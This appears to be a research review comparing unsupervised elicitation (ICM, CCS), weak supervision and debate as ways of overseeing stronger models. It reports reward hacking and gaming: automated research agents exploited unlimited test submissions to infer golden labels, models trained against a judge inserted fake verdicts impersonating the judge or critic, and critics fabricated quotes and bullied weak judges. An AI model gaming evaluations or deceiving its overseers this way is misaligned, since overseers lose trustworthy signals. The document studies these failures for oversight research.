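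This result doesn't show that ICM and debate perform equally well, because the elicitation baseline doesn't search for labels that predict each other, as ICM does. The code release includes a version of the baseline with examples in the prompt, but according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of that release, the researchers left it out of the main experiments because Qwen3-4B-Base is poor at learning from examples. With Llama, Shrivastava and colleagues got much of the benefit of golden labels by adding examples with random labels, so a zero-shot method could fall well short of ICM. But ICM also depends on learning from examples in the prompt, so it might do badly with Qwen3-4B-Base as the student.

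Critic training omits half of a debate because nobody answers the critic. That may not matter much, since Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening assessment provided almost all the benefit of their debates. The size of the judge is a bigger concern. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a 7-billion-parameter judge was too weak to learn much from a debate, and the judge here is one-fourteenth that size. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also note that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on models this small. Debate training and ICM rely on these approaches, so the current testbeds put both at a disadvantage.

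These PGRs are also hard to compare with ICM's 0.96 on GSM8K, because they use the teacher's accuracy as the floor, while ICM's uses the strong model's zero-shot accuracy. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 70% zero-shot and 90% after training on golden labels. A method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.5 with the teacher's accuracy as the floor, but only 0.25 with the student's zero-shot accuracy.

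### What automated researchers achieved on the testbeds

The main purpose of the testbeds was to find out whether AI agents could do this research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the baselines, tools for training models and a forum for sharing results. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preference. The table shows five other methods they found.

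| Method | PGR on chat | What it does with the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Checks them against a truth direction in the student's activations |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Corrects them using the student's own zero-shot preferences |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half that best fit the student's internal representation of the items |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the confident half first, then on everything |
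| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens the labels that the student has trouble learning |

The CCS hybrid uses no golden labels to choose a layer or to decide which of the probe's two groups is the true one, whereas earlier tests of CCS used them for both. It takes the layer with the lowest CCS loss and labels the two groups in whichever way agrees with the teacher on most items.

The method then compares the probe's labels with the teacher's. It trains more often on items where the two agree and almost never on items where they disagree, since one of the labels must then be wrong. After one pass of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make the student's predictions more confident and more consistent, meaning that the student favours the same response when the two swap places. A student that gives 90% to whichever response comes first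 would be confident but inconsistent. The final prediction is an average over 16 students trained this way.

This is the best evidence so far that unsupervised elicitation and weak supervision work well together. Even a poor teacher can supply the one bit of information that CCS lacks, as long as it is right more often than not. But we can't tell from the score of 0.93 how much CCS contributes, because averaging 16 models often improves accuracy no matter how they were trained.

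The MDL curriculum raises doubts about the hand-tuned baselines. It uses the same teacher's labels as the plain baseline and changes only the order of training and the learning rate. These changes alone supposedly raise PGR from at most 0.23 to 0.68. Either the baselines were far from their best or the agents' scores are inflated, and probably both are partly true. If a few days of extra tuning can triple a method's PGR, the hand-tuned scores are a poor basis for ranking elicitation against critic training.

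The scores may well be inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them use the test set to choose between methods. Some agents trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next model. Others worked out the golden labels by submitting their predictions twice, with the answer to one item changed, and seeing which version got the higher PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that only a very strict limit, of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours, would suppress these tricks.

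The researchers took two methods found on chat preference and applied them to mathematics and code, changing only the training settings where needed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a shorter account of the project, reports the results. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the hand-tuned baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot answers, which were much less accurate for code.

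These scores are more credible than the 0.97, since the agents did not develop the methods on these datasets. But the mathematics testbed contains several solutions to each problem, and the most frequent answer is often the correct one, so a program can score well just by counting answers. For example, if five solutions end in 72, 72, 72, 24 and 96, and 72 is correct, a program that marks the most frequent answer true and the rest false gets all five labels right without reading the working. Testing on the harder AIME problems would not expose this, because Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that such shortcuts work there too. A method developed on chat preference is unlikely to count answers, so the shortcut may not explain the 0.94. It would be a serious problem for anyone who ran ICM on this testbed, however, because ICM's rule for mathematics already groups solutions by their final answer,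 and a search for coherent labels could easily settle on the largest group. A test of ICM here would therefore need a majority vote as a baseline.

The code testbed had similar loopholes. Agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which models were usually right. They also wrote and ran unit tests, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

Wen's group then tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which responses people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines this with the strong model's preference, trains the student on the result and repeats. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because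 they asked only for a single letter, A or B, without letting the model reason first. This was not the best method, which scored 0.97, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether that one would transfer.

Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, which include unsupervised elicitation and methods that use a model's internals, but not debate or critique. The agents spent 800 hours improving the unsupervised elicitation side of the comparison, so these results don't show how good debate is.

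### Weak supervision with help from debate

In the original weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor labelled the data without help. Debate could improve these labels by having two copies of the strong model argue about each item before the weak model reads the arguments and assigns a label. The strong model then trains on those labels. This setup allows a comparison of debate and plain weak supervision with the same models, data and final test.

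Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tested debate on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The weak teacher, Qwen-1.8B-Chat, had to mark one proposed answer to each question as right or wrong. Qwen-7B was both the debater and the student. One copy defended the answer and another attacked it, and both could revise their explanations after reading the opponent's.

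They also tested a simpler kind of help, in which the strong model wrote background knowledge about the question without arguing for either label.

| Help for the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
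| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

Debate did not improve the teacher's accuracy, while background knowledge raised it by more than seven points. In one failed debate, for example, the teacher had to judge whether organic chemistry is the chemistry of hydrogen. Without a debate, the teacher correctly rejected this claim. In the debate, one side argued that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms, the other replied that organic compounds are those containing carbon, and the teacher accepted the claim.

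Sang and colleagues give two explanations for their debate results. The more convincing one is that the debaters were base models with little ability to follow instructions, and the long transcripts confused a very small judge. Neither the debaters nor the judge had been trained for debate. Sang and colleagues also suggest that debate suits subjective questions better than factual ones, but this doesn't fit well with the large gains Elasky and colleagues saw on programming problems, which also have definite answers.

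The last column shows why comparing methods by training a student on their labels requires a much larger test set than comparing the labels themselves. The student was far more accurate than its teacher in every row, but its accuracy varied much less between rows. A gain of 7.3 points for the teacher became 2.2 points for the student. In a separate experiment with GPT-2 models, Sang and colleagues found that the more accurate of two sets of labels produced a slightly less accurate student (73.1% against 73.8%).

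Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reached the opposite conclusion about debate. They fine-tuned the small model on ground-truth labels, with debates between copies of the large model as context, so that it could learn which arguments were reliable. The small model then labelled new items for training the large model. They also combined several small models, which helped them handle long arguments. On language benchmarks from OpenAI's original weak-to-strong work, the combination of debate and multiple small models did better than weak supervision without it.

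Training the judge is the most obvious explanation for the difference. Radhakrishnan's Claude 2 judge also improved when it learned from golden labels while reading arguments. But the result supports the combination of debate, judge training and several weak models, not debate alone. Combining weak models can help without any debate, and in Sang's experiment, combining 11 runs added about two points to the teacher's accuracy. A useful control would train the same group of small models on the same golden labels, but give them background knowledge from the strong model instead of a debate.

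*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports a PGR of nearly 80%, using the same kind of confidence term as Burns and colleagues. The paper describes this term as an extension of the debate framework, but the term involves no arguments and no judge, so the figure is not evidence about debate.

### Do debate and ICM have the same objective?

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues compare the methods theoretically. Their explanation of why bootstrapping and ICM work also applies to debate, which they call an exact instance of coherence optimisation.

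Suppose a model has to answer $N$ questions, and write $a_n$ for its answer to question $n$. The coherence of the whole set is

$$\chi = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

In the same notation, ICM's mutual predictability is

$$f_{\text{MP}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 P(a_n \mid \text{all the other answers})$$

Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with sauces. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest put mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. More people put mustard on burgers than mayonnaise (35% against 30%), but mayonnaise on both is the most common pair, so it has the highest coherence, $\log_2 0.3 \approx -1.74$, compared with $\log_2 0.175 \approx -2.51$ for mustard and ketchup.

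Mutual predictability also favours mayonnaise, with a score of about 0 against −2, because someone who puts it on one will almost certainly put it on the other. But the two measures can disagree. If 1% of people put vinegar on both and nobody puts it on only one, the vinegar pair also has a mutual predictability of 0, even though its coherence is −6.6. Mutual predictability measures how well the answers support each other and ignores how likely the set was to begin with. Qiu and colleagues argue that the difference matters less with many questions, since the model can usually predict an answer well from only some of the others.

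They use Gibbs sampling because there are far too many possible sets of answers to check every one. The sampler picks one question at random, draws a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. In the long run, it visits each set with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi}$, where a higher $\beta$ makes coherent sets more likely. It would choose mayonnaise for both 30% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 68% of the time with $\beta = 4$.

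This procedure becomes a debate if the only two questions are why a proposition is correct and why it is incorrect. The answers are then opposing arguments, and redrawing one answer given the other means that one side rewrites its argument after reading its opponent's. Repeating this step produces an exchange between two debaters. A long enough exchange therefore favours pairs of arguments with high coherence, in which each side has anticipated what the other would say.

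This is correct if the debaters take turns. But in the paper's pseudocode they write at the same time, each replying to the other's previous argument. The proof doesn't cover this case, although Qiu and colleagues state that it does, because it requires that only one answer change per step. When both change at once, each new argument depends on the other side's old argument, not its current one, and in the long run the two current arguments become statistically independent. In the sauce example with $\beta = 1$, the sampler would choose mayonnaise for both about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) instead of 30%. Making the debaters alternate would fix this.

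A more important limitation is that the construction has no judge, and neither debater tries to win. Each debater writes an argument for its side that is likely under the model, given what the other side has just written. The theorem therefore does not address Irving and colleagues' hope that honesty is the best way to persuade a judge.

However long a debate runs, it ends with one argument for the proposition and one against. A judge still has to read both and decide, and the theorem does not cover how accurate the judge would be. ICM needs no judge, because the coherent set of labels it finds is its answer. So the shared objective is no reason to expect debate with a judge and ICM to be equally accurate on the same questions, or to make the same mistakes. A judge may also know things that the debaters' pretrained model does not, and the theory does not account for this.

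### Experiments on coherence

One of the experiments by Qiu and colleagues compares coherence with a kind of judge, though none of them includes debate or ICM. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, then scored the solutions in groups of about five related problems. The "judge" score was the log-probability that the model gave to each solution separately. The coherence score was the log-probability of the whole group minus the sum of the separate log-probabilities, which measures how much the solutions help to predict each other.

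The judge score was higher for the deceptive solutions, while the coherence score was higher for the honest ones. This is interesting because the tiny model could hardly have understood the mathematics. But the baseline is weak, because the probability of a text mostly reflects how natural it looks, and nobody asked the model whether the solution was correct or showed it a critique. It is also unclear whether the coherence score would still be higher for honest solutions if the other model were trained to deceive, since that model could learn to make its wrong solutions coherent.

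Another experiment used Gibbs sampling to improve a small Llama model's answers to GSM8K problems. In each round, the researchers put some of the model's current answers in the prompt as examples and had it answer the other problems again. Sampling only from these prompts sometimes made the answers collapse into a narrow, inaccurate pattern, so the researchers drew half the samples from the original prompt. After 40 rounds, accuracy on 200 new problems had risen from about 30% to 38–40%.

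Meta, which developed the model, reports that it scores 44.4% on GSM8K with different prompts, so the sampler probably brought out an ability the model already had. The experiment did not test arbitrary answers as examples. Given how much random labels helped in the experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, some of the gain may come simply from showing the model what an answer looks like. The score also is not comparable to ICM's 77% on GSM8K, because this model had to solve the problems, while ICM's had to judge whether given solutions were correct.

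Some evidence supports using base models to measure coherence, including in research on ICM. Qiu and colleagues took open-ended answers from eight chat models and compared the coherence of each model's answers with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. As the model measuring coherence got larger, the agreement between coherence and rating improved most for base models and least for ordinary chat models. However, LMArena votes measure what people like, which is not always what is true.

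In the experiment most relevant to the risks of optimising coherence, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The answers converged on a shared tone. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the setup in which this effect was clearest, and two others gave less consistent results. Still, the experiment shows that a search for coherence can settle on a style that has nothing to do with whether the answers are correct. True-or-false labels have no style, but ICM could still settle on some other property that the true statements in a dataset happen to share.

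## Training a model on verdicts or on its own labels

Most of the scores so far come from marking answers that a model had already written. But developers want labels and verdicts mainly for training, and training changes the answers. A model that is rewarded whenever a judge approves its solution learns to write solutions that the judge approves. These are mostly correct at first, but later they can contain mistakes that the judge overlooks. This is called reward hacking, and it can ruin a method whose labels looked excellent before training.

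### How an accurate judge can train a bad model

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are correct, 39% contain ordinary mistakes, and 1% contain a mistake hidden by a trick, such as a confident claim that the result is well known. The judge approves 90% of the correct solutions, 10% of those with ordinary mistakes, and all of those with hidden mistakes. It therefore judges 89% of the solutions correctly.

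Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of solution by its approval rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If kind $k$ starts with share $s_k$ and has approval rate $a_k$, its share after $t$ rounds is

$$s_k(t) = \frac{s_k\, a_k^{\,t}}{\sum_j s_j\, a_j^{\,t}}$$

| Rounds of training | Correct solutions | Solutions the judge approves | Judge's MCC |
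|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | −0.03 |
| 20 | 88% | 91% | −0.11 |
| 40 | 47% | 95% | −0.24 |

After three rounds, the ordinary mistakes have almost disappeared. But the judge still approves tricks slightly more often than correct solutions, so the share of tricks keeps growing until they make up more than half of the total. The approval rate rises throughout, so someone without golden labels would see only improvement.

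The judge's MCC falls sharply long before the model gets worse, because nearly all the mistakes left after three rounds are ones the judge cannot detect. A falling MCC is therefore an early warning rather than proof that accuracy has already dropped. Real training is more complicated than this example, partly because a model can discover tricks it never used at the start.

### Debate training on mathematics

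In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge, whose weights stayed fixed, could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The stronger model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

For each problem, the model wrote a solution and then, as critic, attacked it. It could reason privately before writing in either role. The judge read both the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes approved it, the solution earned a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25. The critic serves only to improve the reward, and developers would keep only the model's first answer after training.

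Adding the critic raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but the more important difference came after the peak. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Kenton and colleagues needed golden labels to locate the 72.6% peak. A developer without them would have to guess when to stop training, and could easily end up with a worse model than the peak scores suggest.

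The judge-only model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One problem concerns a secretary whose boss puts nine letters on a pile in order during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 before lunch. The question is how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch. The model reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and that letter 9 always comes next, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has returned to the older letters. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k + 2$ possibilities, so the correct total is

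$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

The model's solution included invented verdicts such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name). The judge repeated the faulty argument and approved it.

Late in debate training, the model no longer used these tricks, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the critic helped the judge by pointing out that a solution relied on a minimum value the variables could never reach. The judge checked the claim and rejected the solution.

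Hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of the problems, the judge-only model learned to win approval even faster. They suggest that a judge's weakness may be much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems could worsen a model's behaviour on many others.

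It is less certain how much of this improvement comes from the critic. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Smaller steps alone could delay hacking. The three judge-only runs differ only in their random seeds, so they don't test this explanation. However, contests between earlier and later versions of the two players suggest that both had roughly stopped improving after about 40% of training, so hacking was probably not about to appear. A judge-only run with the lower learning rate would be a useful control.

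The estimated 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak is also overstated, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the judge-only model hacked very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in MCC, and letting the model rebut the critique slowed it further. With a rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the normal judge and only a critic. A rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, nor did it in most experiments that used debate without training.

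Kenton and colleagues also told the model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, both with and without a critic. This is a mild test of dishonesty, since a model can drop an instruction in a prompt much more easily than a goal it has learned in training.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

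The critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy collapsed, according to the team's blog post on the project. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it.

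The main experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. This stabilised training but did not make the critic honest. One of the two prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on getting them rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It also used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict in its favour. With the weakened judge, it often made up quotes from the solution.

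A 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. It is also hard to know whether a limit is strict enough. Developers would notice a critic that won almost every debate, but without golden labels they could easily miss one that misled the judge in a tenth of debates.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which another team trained Qwen3-30B on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic also got better at misleading the weaker judge. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then attack it in the final turn, when no reply was possible. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

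The model's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge approves 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the model still gets more reward for being correct. But these verdicts would be nearly useless for telling whether a particular solution is right.

The two teams explain the critic's behaviour differently. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that Qwen could already solve most of the problems and the judge could mark most solutions correctly. They think this is why the other team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic has fewer real errors to find on a task this easy. The other team mainly blames the debate rules, which reward the critic for every rejection and give it the last word.

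Those rules cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton's critic had the same incentive and spoke last in the main experiment. Critique length may matter more. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words, and Kenton's critic also dominated when it had no word limit. The Qwen experiment also used a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and Kenton's weakened judge was similarly easy to bluff.

Other versions of debate also have incentive problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in a game between provers and an estimator, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

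### Selecting the best of many answers instead of training

Training debaters is expensive, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used best-of-N selection instead. A model writes many solutions, and its answer is the one the judge scores highest among N drawn at random. A larger N selects more strongly for solutions the judge scores highly, much as longer training does, but it doesn't change the model.

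The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to 50, the probability that the solution with rank $r$ wins after $n$ draws is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n$$

The solution the judge scores highest is therefore selected 2% of the time with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The same calculation applies to the critic, except that selection favours the critiques that most lower the solution's score.

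The researchers tested 28 problems from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean), with Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge. Selecting for the judge's approval raised approval but lowered accuracy on the programming problems, while on the grid puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Whether a weak judge's approval is a good target can therefore depend on the task.

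Adding an unselected critique reduced judge hacking on programming and Lean. Also adding rebuttals helped on programming and grids but hurt on Lean. Giving the model more thinking tokens instead of a debate worked less well than debate on programming and grids but better on Lean.

Selecting the most damaging critiques did not measurably change overall accuracy compared with using ordinary ones, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A follow-up analysis in the discussion under the post found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique mostly did not. More critiques may therefore help mainly by making the judge's score less noisy.

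One programming problem shows how a critique can win for a bad reason. The solution used a made-up formula for the expected length of a random walk on a tree. The winning critique tried a tree with two branches of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and argued that the correct answer is 4. The judge's estimated probability that the solution was correct fell to zero, compared with 0.59 after a weaker critique. The correct answer is actually 5, so the critique was right that the formula fails, even though the answer it gave was wrong.

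In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the model. Arcadia Alignment, however, got most of the benefit from a critic that never improved.

The difference in optimisation pressure could explain this. Best-of-20 selection only chooses among answers the model already writes, and it treats each problem separately. Training can gradually make a rare trick universal, as happened with the impersonated verdicts, and a model could learn to beat a frozen critic in the same way. I would therefore trust best-of-N more to find bad debate rules quickly than to show that a set of rules will still work under training.

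### An assistant trained with an ICM reward

The best evidence on training with unsupervised labels comes from a chat assistant. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label which response in each pair was better, then trained a reward model on those labels to score the assistant's responses in place of human raters. For comparison, they trained another reward model on production-quality human labels.

For these long inputs, they used the variant of ICM that relies on fine-tuning. It works as follows:

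1. The model labels every pair zero-shot.
2. The researchers divide the pairs into groups, and for each group they fine-tune a copy of the model on the labels of all the others.
3. That copy relabels the group it has not seen.
4. Where labels contradict each other, the most confident one stands and the rest change to fit it.
5. The researchers merge the groups, train the model on the new labels and repeat.

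This procedure never compares the score of the whole label set before and after a change, so it is closer to the bootstrapping of Shrivastava and colleagues than to the original search. Its success is therefore good evidence for training on consistent self-made labels, but weaker evidence that the search for mutual predictability is necessary.

In the revised version of the paper, the reward models used 5,000 preference pairs and the assistant was based on Claude Sonnet 4. It trained for 250,000 episodes, each a response scored by the reward model. A reward model based on Claude Opus 4 then scored the results. On average, the assistant trained with ICM labels matched the one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

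The reward models' own scores help to explain the weakness. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response, ICM's Sonnet-based reward model averaged 79%, which was 6 points higher than one trained on 512 human labels but lower than one trained on 5,000. On two difficult test sets, covering chat and mathematics, most of the reward models scored near chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues suspect, as Shrivastava and colleagues did with large training sets, that unsupervised labels could not add to what the model had already learned.

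The first version of the paper reported a different experiment, which readers may still see cited. It trained an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku for only 20,000 episodes. The ICM reward model beat its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench, 75.0% to 72.2%, and the resulting assistant won 60% of direct comparisons. The newer result is the better guide to current models, and it supports only the claim that ICM matches human supervision.

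### Whether an ICM reward survives long training

The designs differ too much to say whether debate or ICM produces the better reward.

| Experiment | Source of reward | Yardstick for the result | Test for over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Frozen judge, with a critic that trains too | True answers | Yes, throughout training |
| Concurrent Qwen experiment | Frozen judge, with a critic that trains too | True answers | Yes, throughout training |
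| Arcadia Alignment | Frozen judge, used to select answers | True answers | Yes, up to best of 20 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward model trained on ICM labels | Another reward model | None described |

Earlier work on training debaters does not fill the gap. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model through self-play on QuALITY, but they assigned the answers it had to defend, so they could not show whether its own answers improved.

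The ICM assistant kept up with the human-supervised one over 250,000 episodes, which is encouraging because it would probably have fallen behind if the ICM reward had been much easier to exploit. But another reward model scored the assistants, and it may share some of the same weaknesses. If both reward models give higher scores to confident or flattering responses, for example, an assistant that learned to exploit this would look better than it was.

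A similar average at the end of training also gives little evidence of how the assistant's quality changed during training. The assistant might still have been improving, or it might have passed its peak. Wen and colleagues do not describe this change, so nobody can tell from this result whether another 250,000 episodes would help or hurt.

A reward made from a model's own labels is a particular worry because an assistant and a reward model that start from the same pretrained model may share misconceptions. The assistant would then tend to make exactly the mistakes that its reward model rewards. In the example at the start of this section, tricks overtake correct solutions after about 39 rounds if tricks start at 1% of the total, but after only about 17 rounds if they start at 10%, replacing some of the ordinary mistakes.

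Running ICM again on the assistant's newest responses might catch some of the tricks, because the labels would then cover what the assistant currently writes. It would not help with a misconception that is coherent under the pretrained model. A critic could help with that only if it did not share the misconception, and a critic trained from the same pretrained model might share it.

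## Which comparisons are missing, and why published scores cannot be subtracted

No published study appears to have run ICM and debate on the same items, let alone trained the same model with a reward from each. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tests ICM on predicting the majority answer for a given persona. It compares ICM with zero-shot prompting, golden labels, and labels that are as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, but not with debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released software for comparing oversight methods, but demonstrated it on debate.

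Comparing ICM and debate by subtracting scores from separate papers can give the wrong answer, even when the benchmark has the same name in both papers.

### What researchers have measured

In the table, "measured" means someone ran the method on this kind of task and scored it against golden labels. "Other form" means an important part of the method, task or score differed. The QuALITY column includes only results on that dataset.

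| Method | QuALITY | Mathematics | Factual questions | Code | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Not found | Measured (GSM8K) | Measured (TruthfulQA) | Other form (bash commands) | Measured (Alpaca) |
| ICM | Not found | Measured (GSM8K) | Measured (TruthfulQA, with a leak) | Other form (training an assistant) | Measured (Alpaca) |
| Weak supervision | Not found | Measured (DAPO, AIME) | Measured (SciQ) | Measured (TACO) | Measured (HelpSteer) |
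| Assigned consultancy | Measured | Measured (GSM8K) | Measured (TruthfulQA) | Other form (programs for GSM8K) | Not found |
| Open consultancy | Other form (reused runs) | Measured | Other form (reused runs) | Measured (CodeContests+) | Not found |
| Debate | Measured | Measured (GSM8K) | Measured (TruthfulQA) | Measured (CodeContests+) | Other form (critic only) |

Canavan and colleagues ran CCS on sequences of bash commands, but the task was to tell malicious sequences from safe ones, not correct programs from incorrect ones. The "reused runs" in the table are the assigned consultancies that Kenton and colleagues selected because the consultant happened to be assigned the answer it preferred. The mathematics cell for open consultancy comes from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which in June 2026 added mathematics to their work on code and logic. For preferences,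 the nearest thing to debate is the critic training that Wen, Qiu and colleagues used as a baseline.

Nineteen of the table's 30 cells contain a measurement, but few of them use the same items as a measurement in the other half of the table. Wen and colleagues ran CCS and ICM on the same data, and Kenton and colleagues did the same for debate and consultancy. Weak supervision is the main link between the halves, because Sang and colleagues, and later Lang, Huang and Li, used debate to improve a weak teacher's labels.

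BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, was one of the ten datasets in the original CCS paper. Kenton and colleagues used it for hidden-text debates, in which the judge does not see the passage, whereas the model in the CCS experiments did. They also suspect that models know many of the answers without the passage.

Comparing studies is hard even within debate research. Elasky and colleagues did not try to fully reconcile their results with earlier ones because the protocols, tasks and judges were too different.

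### Two scores on GSM8K

On GSM8K, ICM's 77% is the share of single solutions that a fine-tuned Llama correctly labeled as right or wrong. In the debates by Kenton and colleagues, the judge saw two solutions, knew that exactly one was right, and had to pick it. This is usually easier, because a model that would approve a fairly good wrong solution on its own may still reject it when the right solution is beside it and looks better.

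A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that half of all solutions are right and that a scorer gives each solution a number. For wrong solutions, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For right ones, the mean is $d$ and the standard deviation is also 1. The best cut-off for marking single solutions is halfway between the means, so

$$\text{accuracy on single solutions} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

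where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 77% gives $d \approx 1.48$.

Now give the scorer one right and one wrong solution, with independent scores. It chooses correctly whenever the right one scores higher. The difference between the two scores has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{accuracy on pairs} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx \Phi(1.04) \approx 0.85$$

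The scorer is the same, but its accuracy is eight points higher. Suppose a debate judge chose the right solution 82% of the time (an invented figure). Debate would seem to beat ICM by five points, but the model trained on ICM's labels might have scored 85% on the same pairs.

The 85% is only an illustration, because the scores of two solutions to the same problem are probably not independent. If their correlation is $\rho$, accuracy on pairs becomes

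$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

Some problems may make every solution look plausible, which raises both scores. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, accuracy on pairs is 93%. But if a model treats a wrong answer as correct, it will score the wrong solution too high and the right one too low, which makes the correlation negative. A popular misconception could have this effect on TruthfulQA. Accuracy is 82% with $\rho = -0.3$, and it falls back to 77% in the extreme case of $\rho = -1$.

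The cut-off also matters. If it is one standard deviation too high, the same scorer judges only 68% of single solutions correctly but still gets 85% of independent pairs right. Zero-shot prompting may have this problem, so a model with accuracy near 50% may still be able to rank solutions.

It would be better to calculate accuracy on pairs from the model's actual scores. This would require no new training, because ICM's GSM8K test set has one right and one wrong solution to each problem, according to Shrivastava and colleagues. Canavan and colleagues have already used Wen's solutions in one experiment where the task was to identify the right solution in each pair, and in another where they reported AUROC over all the solutions. AUROC is closer to accuracy on pairs than ordinary accuracy is, but it mostly compares solutions to different problems.

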